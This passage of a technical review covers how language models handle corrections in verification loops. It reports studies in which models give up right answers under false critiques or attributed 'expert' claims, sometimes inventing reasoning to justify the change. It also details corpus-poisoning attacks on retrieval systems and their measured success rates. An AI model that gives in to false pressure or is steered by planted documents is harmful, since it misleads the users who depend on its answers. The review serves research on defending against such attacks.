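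Errors on the 574 questions with a passage are harder to excuse, because the passage is supposed to settle the answer, and a web page about a different date or a different sense of the question should not override it. Ming and colleagues found similar falls in accuracy on these questions. The ARC-Challenge figures with invented evidence give a cleaner estimate of the effect of false facts, because the team did not select those questions for being open to dispute. WAFER-QA is better evidence that a critic can steer a generator towards an unwanted answer by quoting genuine sources selectively. A filter that checks whether each quotation is authentic would let all of these quotations through.

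### Repeated objections

The team also ran the hypercritical critic for four rounds. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 fell after one objection and rose after the next. One of the most common sequences for an individual question was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. This is most likely because the critic objects to every answer, so a model that gives way easily abandons the right answer in one round and the wrong one in the next. Most loops stop after a fixed number of rounds, so with such a model the quality of the released answer could depend on whether that number is odd or even. Alternating sequences like this were not among the most common for o4-mini.

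Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, repeated the exercise on newer models that all reason before answering. Whenever a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it faced eight challenges in random order, which ranged from mild doubt to insults to a suggested wrong answer. None of the challenges contained evidence. The published counts give the share of right answers that each model abandoned at least once:

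| Model | Right at first | Abandoned at least once | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52.3 |

Reasoning did not guarantee stability. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models in the study but was also the least stable. It usually returned to the right answer later, but in 94 cases it switched between right and wrong at least three times. Its accuracy averaged 86.3% over the eight rounds, compared with 91.3% for the older GPT-4o and 98.9% for GPT-5.1. These models are now about a year old, and models of the same generation differed widely, so their successors may not all behave alike.

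### The verdict, the alternative and the reasons

A correction message typically includes a claim that the answer was wrong, a different answer, and reasons. Several newer experiments help show which of these leads models to accept a wrong answer.

A critic can make a model abandon a right answer just by calling it wrong, without citing evidence. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a language model trained for chemistry by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones, so the verdict acted as an instruction to change the answer. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, the verdict lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points early in training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points after the last stage.

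*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) distinguishes telling a model that its answer was wrong from criticising its reasoning. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, harmful flips came from the statement that the earlier answer had been wrong. When the researchers criticised the structure of the reasoning without that statement, neither model abandoned any right answers. With only 20 right answers per model, however, the test could easily have missed a true flip rate of 10%. The criticism was also not meant to deceive, so the result doesn't show that invented evidence is harmless. It does suggest a simple precaution, which is to send the generator the evidence without telling it that its answer was wrong. Whoever runs the loop would need to test whether this also prevents some justified repairs.

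Naming a particular wrong answer seems to matter a great deal. In the eight-round experiment, the message that suggested one had the highest or second-highest flip rate for every model. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested such suggestions by asking four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. They asked each question first on its own and then with one added sentence that attributed a fixed wrong option to some source without arguing for it. The table gives the share of initially right answers that switched to that option.

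| Model | Attributed to an expert (%) | To most people (%) | To another AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 |

Across all four models, the expert's opinion overturned 41.1% of right answers and the majority's overturned 12.5%. This isn't obviously over-deference, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the models had no way to know that it was fabricated. When the expert endorsed the right option, accuracy rose from about 49% to 85%, a benefit that a model would lose by ignoring experts. But these experts existed only in a sentence that anyone could have typed. The figures were low for opinions attributed to another AI, which is what the verifier in a corrective loop usually is. They suggest that passing off the verifier's opinion as an authority's makes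 the loop's mistakes more persuasive.

Models also differed in how they used a stated track record. Gemma switched away from 1.3% of its right answers when told that the source was right 20% of the time, and from 58.6% when told 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while those of GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly changed. Telling the generator how reliable its verifier has been would therefore influence some models and not others, and an attacker could also falsify that number. Averaged over four kinds of source, Claude switched away from more right answers in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu (20% to 24%) than in English (3.8%), although the questions were not translations of each other and may have differed in difficulty.

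In the eight-round experiment, by contrast, a user's claim to be an expert had less effect on most models than any other challenge did. That user did not suggest a different answer, and the models could reason before they replied. Either difference might explain the weaker effect, but no experiment here tests them separately.

### How far reasoning protects

Letting a model reason before it answers usually makes it harder to mislead. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six older models with and without written reasoning when a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a professor. Among questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, reasoning cut the share on which it adopted the professor's answer from 77.3% to 44.2%. For o3-mini, the share fell from 21.8% to 11.6%, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 16.0% to 25.1%.

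When models reasoned first and still adopted the suggested answer, their reasoning sometimes contained miscalculations or invented facts that led to it. In a corrective loop, a plausible derivation like this may get a wrong answer past both the user and the next check, whereas an unexplained change would at least look suspicious.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It studies fast decision models, a new type that picks an action on a web page and reports a confidence level without writing any reasoning. Each of the 1,440 artificial tasks shows some records, a comment from an outsider and a few buttons, and asks for a simple calculation. The attacker controls only the comment and inserts one short false claim, labelled as verified. The records stay accurate and visible. Each task is a single decision, with no earlier answer and no flag, so the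 paper tests only how a model treats a false "verified" claim.

The critic's claim is either a false conclusion or a false reading of the evidence. Suppose the records give A as 2 and B as 3, and the task is to say whether A is greater than B. A false conclusion would be that A is greater. A false reading would be that the figures stand for −2 and −3, which implies the wrong answer without stating it. In a corrective loop, a false conclusion resembles an injected fact that supplies a wrong value, and a false reading resembles a verifier's mistaken reason, such as the claim that a threshold applies to a different measurement.

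Without a false claim, the four fast models chose correctly 91.0% of the time on average. False conclusions produced the attacker's target on 57% to 63% of tasks for three of the models and on 19% for the fourth, Jev 1.14. False readings succeeded on 43% to 71% of tasks and affected Jev 1.14 the most, so a developer who tested only false conclusions would have judged that model fairly safe. False conclusions worked better on hard calculations, where copying the stated result is easier than working it out. False readings worked better on easy ones, because the model did the arithmetic correctly from a false premise.

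High confidence did not mean a decision was safe to accept. On clean pages, Jev 1.13 was at least 95% confident in 1,091 of its decisions, and only 2 of those were wrong. On pages with a false conclusion, it was at least 95% confident in 484 decisions, of which 464 were wrong. A loop that accepted confident revisions and sent the rest to a person would have let nearly all of those errors through.

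Instructions helped unevenly. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore all outside information cut the combined success rate of the two attacks from 61.6% to 10.1%, but a corrective loop can't use that instruction because its purpose is to have the generator use what it inserts. Telling the model to weigh outside claims against the records lowered the success rate of false conclusions from 62.4% to 43.8% but raised the rate for false readings from 60.7% to 66.7%. The same happened with two of the other three models. A false premise apparently gains influence when the model thinks harder about it but has no room to check it.

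The team then compared OpenAI's Luna Decisions, one of the four fast models, with GPT-6 Luna, which is built on the same base model but can reason. They used 48 of the tasks and gave the models no instruction about outside claims.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right answers despite a false claim (%) | False conclusion succeeded (%) | False reading succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 29.2 | 66.7 | 56.3 |
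| GPT-6 Luna, none | 54.2 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 83.3 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 91.7 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 92.7 | 4.2 | 10.4 |

Low effort meant about 30 tokens of reasoning and a response time of 1.8 seconds instead of 0.2. When the prompt also told the model to weigh outside claims against the records, it reached 95.8% at low effort and 99.0% at high effort. The paper's headline compares that 95.8% with 38.5% for Luna Decisions under the same instruction and attributes the gap to skipped reasoning. Skipped reasoning explains only part of the gap, since GPT-6 Luna reached 68.8% with no reasoning at all, but its improvement from no reasoning to low effort is still large. Without reasoning, false conclusions succeeded more often than false readings. With reasoning, false readings succeeded more often, but by only three or four of the 48 tasks at low,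 medium and high effort.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found a case in which step-by-step reasoning did not clearly protect models from wrong suggestions. They tested eight models, each with and without such reasoning, on 20 probability puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11% in relative terms, and a wrong answer with a flawed human-written justification lowered it by 7%. When the justification was instead a wrong solution another model had produced for the same puzzle in earlier tests, accuracy fell by 34%. Every model did worse, and some of the best at solving the puzzles unaided were among the most easily misled.

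The sample was small, at twenty puzzles, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that tend to mislead solvers. But the most damaging text was an unintentional mistake by a capable model. A generator receives the same kind of text when a language-model verifier wrongly flags its answer and explains why.

Much of the disagreement between these results is probably due to differences in what the model can check. In the browser tasks, the true figures were on the page, and one line of arithmetic was enough to expose the false claim. In the probability puzzles, the false argument made the same tempting mistake that the model was likely to make on its own. The derived rates for o4-mini fit this explanation, rising from 3% on school science to about 20% on obscure facts, which a model has to remember because it can't work them out. A threshold from a hospital's private guidelines would be even harder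 to check, because a generator that has never seen the guidelines has only the critic's claims to reason from.

Training a model to resist pushback can also make it less responsive to genuine evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried such training on four small open models. Before training, a user who doubted the answer and suggested a wrong one overturned between 17% and 74% of right answers, depending on the model. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist this pressure lowered the rate by 32.9 points. It also lowered, by about 50 points, the rate at which the model corrected its wrong answers when shown genuine evidence.

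## When models resist correct feedback

False evidence can make a generator abandon a right answer, but a corrective loop also fails if the generator keeps a wrong answer after accurate criticism. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this second failure in *Feedback Friction*, using a loop with no attacker and a critic that could see the right answer. The models still left many errors uncorrected after ten attempts.

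### Ten attempts with an informed critic

The generator, which the paper calls the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver receives feedback and tries again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. The loop ends once the answer is right, so accuracy can never fall and the experiment cannot produce a harmful flip.

The simplest feedback only flagged the attempt as wrong. For more detailed feedback, the team showed the solver the right answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and had it critique its own attempt. The solver could not see the answer when it tried again. In the strongest version, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the critique from the same material. The team instructed both models to point out the mistake without revealing the answer, and a program masked the answer if a critique included it anyway.

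Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because some of the feedback was wrong or unclear. For example, if a solver still missed 20 of 100 questions at the end, 5 because of bad feedback and 15 despite good feedback, its target would be 95%.

All five solvers (three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet) fell short of the target accuracy. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, accuracy typically rose for two to four rounds, then improved more slowly. The best models finished 15% to 25% below target on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, which is a gap of roughly five to seven problems. They finished 3% to 8% below target on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

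The critiques helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with them and about 47% when told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%. The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because each question has four options and trying them in turn would find the right one by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, the team noticed that models often kept to one or two options over repeated rounds of feedback.

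Another model, o4-mini, then sorted the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance, meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver failed to incorporate it. Faulty feedback explained most of the rest. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

Some of this resistance may have been justified. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties, and repeated that answer after GPT-4.1 mini hinted at a different cereal. The answer key lists another crop, but Borlaug's wheat came before the high-yielding rice of the 1960s, so the model was probably right to keep its answer.

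### What might explain the resistance

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this resistance. Longer problems did not make models more resistant, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication. The models also did not all fail on the same questions. Of the AIME problems that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, 35.7% were never solved by any of them. For five-digit multiplication, the figure was only 0.7%.

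Familiarity with the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, also showed no consistent relationship with improvement. Jeripity Venkata found that models were less likely to follow a false sentence about a well-known work, probably because models are more likely to keep a right answer when the subject is popular. In *Feedback Friction* the solver's answer was always wrong, so the two findings need not conflict.

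Confidence is a better candidate. The team had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the replies by final answer. If pᵢ is the estimated probability of answer i, the model's semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Fifty identical answers give an entropy of H = 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. Feedback repaired almost none of the errors where entropy was near zero, but 40% to 80% of them where it was higher. One version of the paper still lists overconfidence among the excluded causes, apparently because an earlier measure, based on the probability of each word, predicted little. Jiang and colleagues instead say in their NeurIPS abstract that confidence predicts resistance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the team took the 50 samples after the model had read the feedback, so a model that gave the same wrong answer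 50 times had already resisted it.

Asking the models did not help, because more than 95% of the time they replied that they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs. One problem asks for the chance that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout drew a smaller rectangle around the centre and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that the true boundary consists of slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. Each line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. The model replied that it had changed its approach, described the slanted lines correctly, and answered 1/4 again. It seems to have accepted the criticism but been unable to apply it. The label "resistance" does not distinguish this from refusing to change.

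### Why models can also give in to false critics

These results are compatible with the finding that false critics overturn many right answers. *Feedback Friction* challenged only wrong answers and withheld the right one, so a solver that dropped its answer still had to find the right one itself.

Suppose a generator answers four-option questions, changes its answer after 60% of objections, and picks each new answer at random from the other three options. If its first answer was right, every change is harmful, so its harmful flip rate is 60%. If its first answer was wrong, only a third of its changes reach the right answer, so its recovery rate is 20%. The generator would therefore seem too easily swayed in an experiment with false critics and resistant to correction in one with true critics, even though it changes its answer equally often in both.

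Critics that give false feedback also tend to supply an answer that the model can copy. A corrective loop that injects the missing fact does the same for true corrections, so *Feedback Friction* probably overstates how often a generator would resist a plainly stated fact. When researchers put a single contradicting sentence in the context, most models adopted it.

### Exact error reports

The models in *Feedback Friction* are now well behind the leading ones, and critiques written by a model can be vague. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, by a different team (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), removed the second problem by using a program as the verifier. In one of its three kinds of task, a model has to write a text of an exact length that contains certain words. After each draft, the program reports the current and target word counts, how many words to add or delete, and which required words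 are missing. The same rules decide whether the draft passes, so the feedback is always complete and correct. Each of 19 models attempted 480 cases of each kind of task, with at most eight revisions.

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the best models needed several rounds to hit an exact word count:

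| Model | First draft (%) | After one revision (%) | After four (%) | After eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

Neither a model's size nor the quality of the first draft reliably predicted whether the model would use correct feedback. When several models revised the same drafts written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded on 76.2% of them and the larger Qwen3 14B on 17.1%.

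In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the task, the model returned a draft identical to an earlier one. When two small models began to repeat themselves, the team erased the earlier drafts and reports from their context. This made the next draft far more likely to be new, but final success rose by only 5 to 11 points. In *Feedback Friction*, discarding answers the solver had already tried also helped but did not close the gap.

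The program was never wrong, and nobody has strong beliefs about how many words a paragraph contains, so a model had no reason to doubt the program's corrections. The experiment therefore tests only whether a model can act on a correction. The two strongest models almost always could, given enough rounds, but this doesn't show whether they would be equally good at deciding which corrections to act on.

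### Feedback from real users

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied less tidy corrections. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user complained about an answer or asked for a better one, and kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. Two models then revised each answer both with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of cases resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B.

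These figures need some caution because another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback, and its agreement with human judgement on these natural cases was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Gemini also had no independent record of the truth, so a case could count as resolved if the model being tested obeyed a user's mistaken complaint.

A second experiment had a better standard of truth because the team planted the errors, for example by reversing cause and effect in a good answer. Here the judge's kappa was 0.81. On a subset of these cases, the researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed:

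| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The weaker model gained much more from an explanation of how to fix the error. An attacker could use the same kind of message to dictate a false answer.

A model acting as judge often failed to recognise a successful correction. The team selected natural cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better without showing it the feedback. It chose the corrected revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, with ties counted as failures. Some of the labels for these cases were doubtful, but on planted errors it still chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time for the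 larger model. Judges seemed to reward improvements in style, and they did worse on errors they could not have fixed themselves. A loop that has a model choose between the old and new answers could therefore discard a successful correction when the generator most needed outside help.

### Room to reconsider

Sometimes a loop only questions the answer, without supplying any facts. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the effect of such a challenge depends on how much the model may write before giving its final answer. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions. After each answer, right or wrong, a message expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The table gives results for two of the models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

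| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

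The models seemed to be merely giving in when they had room for only a few sentences. They corrected far more of their errors when they had room for a page, and abandoned about as many right answers as before, or slightly more.

Lee's break-even rule is a rearrangement of Reitich's. If every answer is challenged, accuracy rises only when it starts below r/(r + h), where r is the recovery rate and h is the harmful flip rate. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, that threshold was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. The model started at about 66%, so the same challenge lowered its accuracy slightly with short replies and raised it with long ones.

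However, the challenge itself may explain little of the improvement. Lee read each model's first answer from its next-word probabilities, before it could write any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to think again might have worked just as well. The largest gains may not carry over to a generator that already reasons before its first answer. The test also used only one challenge and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

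### Telling true corrections from false ones

How often a model accepts corrections is the wrong measure of how well it handles them, because it mixes the model's willingness to change with its ability to tell a true correction from a false one. Suppose a loop flags 200 answers, of which 100 are wrong and receive a true injected fact, and 100 are right and receive a false one.

| | Generator accepts | Generator rejects |
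|---|---|---|
| Injected fact is true | 60 wrong answers repaired | 40 wrong answers remain |
| Injected fact is false | 30 right answers spoiled | 70 right answers remain |

After accepting 90 of the 200 corrections, the generator goes from 100 right answers to 130. Another generator could also accept 90 corrections, 30 true and 60 false, and finish with only 70 right answers.

An operator worried about poisoned facts might make the first generator more stubborn, and one worried about uncorrected errors might make it more compliant. Both changes can backfire:

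| Generator | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| More stubborn | 30 | 15 | 115 |
| More compliant | 90 | 75 | 115 |
| Better at telling them apart | 75 | 15 | 160 |

The stubborn version avoids 15 harmful flips but misses 30 repairs, while the compliant version makes 30 more repairs but also 45 more harmful flips. The last generator accepts as many corrections as the original but performs much better.

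With other numbers, one of the first two changes could help. If a loop injects T true corrections and F false ones, and the generator accepts them at rates s and u respectively, the number of right answers changes by T·s − F·u. The loop helps only if s/u is greater than F/T. If false corrections are at least as common as true ones, the generator has to accept true ones at a higher rate. An attacker can push a loop below this threshold by adding false corrections, which raises F, or by making them more convincing, which raises u.

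Lee produced a real stubborn generator by adding a fixed direction to Qwen3-4B's activations. This cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. The model had no room to reason in this test. Lee then applied the direction mainly where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the actual correctness of each answer instead of a prediction. Ma and colleagues' resistance training had a similar drawback. Longer replies worked better on ARC-Challenge, where Qwen3-4B corrected more than twice as many errors without abandoning any more right answers.

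An evaluation that sends only true corrections will favour compliant models, and stubborn models will have the same advantage if all the corrections are false. A fairer test would mix true and false corrections in the same format and report the acceptance rate for each.

Models may also be able to spot false facts that they don't object to. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), most of the seven models tested objected to a false statement less often when it came inside a request for reading material than when a user asked directly whether it was true. A loop could therefore prompt the generator to judge an injected fact before prompting it to revise, although the study did not test this. This check would help only where the generator knows something about the subject.

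## Poisoned documents in the store that supplies the facts

In the experiments on knowledge conflicts and false critics, researchers put the false text directly into the model's context. Attackers rarely have that access. They can more easily add a document to the store that a system searches, for example by editing a wiki page, publishing a web page or uploading a file to a shared folder. The false text then enters the context if the system retrieves that document. Researchers call this corpus poisoning.

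### Two conditions for a planted document

A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the generator then believes it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Together they give a simple estimate:

attack success rate ≈ P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) measured both factors. For each of 921 questions from Natural Questions, he or she added one plainly worded false passage to a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. An ordinary RAG system retrieved the false passage for about 61.5% of the questions and gave the false answer to 52.1% of those. The product of these two rates is 32.0%, close to the attack's overall success rate of 32.8%.

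An attack almost always fails unless the retriever selects the planted texts and those texts support the false answer. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that the retriever nearly always selected but that didn't support the false answer, the attack succeeded on 1% to 6% of questions. When the texts supported the false answer but the retriever never selected them, it succeeded on 1% or 2%.

### From five documents to one

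The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* chooses some questions and a false answer to each. The attacker can add texts to the store but cannot read it or access the model, and in the harder version of the test also knows nothing about the retriever. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several documents) and 91% from MS-MARCO (a set of web searches). Across all eight models, now several generations old, the success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

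These numbers are impressive partly because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, so the model had almost no true evidence to compare them with. When the system retrieved more than five passages, the extra ones were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. The study is therefore strong evidence that a few texts among millions can make up most of the search results for a chosen question, but weaker evidence about whether a false text can persuade a model that also sees the truth.

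Later attacks addressed that by planting a single document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, CorruptRAG. The attacker again can't see the store, the retriever or the model, but knows the right answer, which is easy to get by asking the system beforehand. With one text per question, two versions of the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset and which of four models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era answered. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text per question, succeeded on 52% to 83%. CorruptRAG's success rate changed little when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of 5.

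One poisoned document may be enough because ordinary search results often contain little good evidence. The team checked 50 questions from Natural Questions with no attack under way, and for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. So a planted passage may compete with only one or two relevant ones.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report a newer attack with the same budget. The attacker knows the question and can add one document, but has no access to the victim's model or retriever. Against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, it succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. However, the stores were tiny, and each contained the planted documents for all 100 target questions at once:

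| Question set | Genuine passages in the store | Planted share of the store (%) | Planted share of retrieved passages (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47 | 47 | 86–91 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33 | 42 | 74–80 |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1 | 14 | 61–63 |

No real store is likely to be nearly half poisoned, and the attack did worst in the largest store. The three sets of questions also differ in other ways, so store size may not be the reason. In a separate run, Lu and colleagues enlarged a HotpotQA store from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents, and ToxicRAG's success varied less with store size than the success of one version of CorruptRAG did. The results come from single runs without error estimates, and the attacks may not have been tested on exactly the same questions.

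In these tests CorruptRAG succeeded on 28% to 77% of questions, far below its original results, so a published success rate depends as much on the models and store as on the attack. Once a false document is in the context, its content seems to matter more than its rank in the search results. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG got a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions but succeeded on 30% to 46%, while ToxicRAG got one ranked first for 47% and succeeded on 86% to 91%.

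### Splitting and reranking

Many RAG systems process documents more than these simple test systems do. They split each document into short pieces (chunks) before indexing it, and a reranker re-sorts the chunks that the retriever finds. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, with and without these steps. The attacker could add or change a limited number of documents but could not alter the models or the users' questions.

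Across six models and three datasets, the older attacks succeeded on 84% to 96% of questions without splitting and reranking, and on 12% to 37% with both. PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 88.2% to 13.3%. The attacks weakened partly because a document can match a question well as a whole even though none of its pieces does. When PoisonedRAG documents were cut into 128-character chunks, the best chunk typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question.

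The protection depends on the attacker not having planned for it. Nie and colleagues designed an attack for such systems. They had no access to the victim's models and used an openly available one similar to the victim's reranker. The attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions in the full pipeline. Limiting chunks to 128 characters, or about 20 words, reduced the success rate to between 70% and 86%, but chunks that short would also break up much of the genuine evidence.

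The large drop for the older attacks is also a little surprising. The texts in the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments were only a few dozen words long, so a 512-character chunk would usually hold a whole one. They also answered the question directly, which rerankers are built to favor. Another team should repeat the comparison before operators rely on splitting and reranking for protection, even against old attacks.

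*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found that chunk size hardly mattered, but it compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. Even the smaller size is roughly four times as long as the longest chunks in the other study, which measured them in characters, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Pereira, Maia and colleagues did not test reranking.

Their main contribution is a comparison of 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, number of retrieved passages, chunking, generator and store. The attacker planted one false passage per question in each poisoned store. The choice of generator had the largest effect on attack success. With other settings equal, the success rate was about 17 percentage points higher for gpt-oss-120b than for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. A retriever that matches by meaning lowered the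 rate by about 7 points compared with keyword search, and one that follows links between documents lowered it by about 14.

Adding a second, clean copy of the store lowered attack success by about 4 points. When the attacker poisoned the second copy too, attack success was about 2 points higher than with a single poisoned store. A second source therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to it, and an automatic copy of the first store would usually contain the same false passage.

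Retrieving more passages can help either the attacker or the defender. In the 432 combinations, retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that the planted one was among them by about 9 percentage points. In the *PoisonedRAG* tests, retrieving more than five made the attack less successful. A longer list probably helps the attacker when a shorter one would miss the planted texts, and the defender when they are already in the results, because the added passages are then mostly genuine and compete with them.

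### How much the attacker must know about the query

Most of these attackers know the exact question in advance. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They measured only whether a planted document reached the top ten results, and no model answered any questions. They used two small stores, SciFact with 5,183 scientific abstracts and NFCorpus with 3,633 medical documents.

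When an attacker knew the whole query and planted one document, that document reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact queries and 88.9% of NFCorpus queries, using a retriever that combined two older search methods. The single document displaced little genuine evidence on SciFact, where the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 64.7%. With five planted documents per query, the share fell to 54.7%, so an attacker who plants more documents can push out true evidence as well as add false evidence.

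The researchers then looked at 162 long SciFact queries with about eleven useful words each. An attacker who knew two of those words, chosen at random, and planted five documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. Knowing four words raised that to 89.5%. Success rates for short queries were also high, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of partial knowledge because two or four words often made up nearly the whole query.

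The search agents in Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* wrote their own queries, which an attacker could not see. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, answered 641 difficult questions that require a series of searches. When the researchers placed a false document directly into the search results, about 80% of the final answers matched the attacker's. Which of the first five searches returned the document made little difference.

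The researchers then planted documents in a store with more than 100,000 genuine ones and left the agents to find them. For the larger model, one document written for each question succeeded on 22.9% of questions and cut accuracy from 21.9% to 9.0%. In a less targeted attack, the researchers planted three documents per question, each about a single fact, and succeeded on 18.5%.

If the agent believed the specific document about 80% of the time when it found it, a success rate of 22.9% would mean that it found the document for roughly 29% of questions. This rough estimate suggests that unpredictable queries reduced the attacker's success mainly by making the agent less likely to find the document, since the agent was no better at rejecting it. Agents that found a false document also searched less and reported higher confidence, often without finding supporting evidence. As with the fast decision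 models, high confidence after reading a false claim was a poor reason to accept the answer.

### Changing how the system reads its documents

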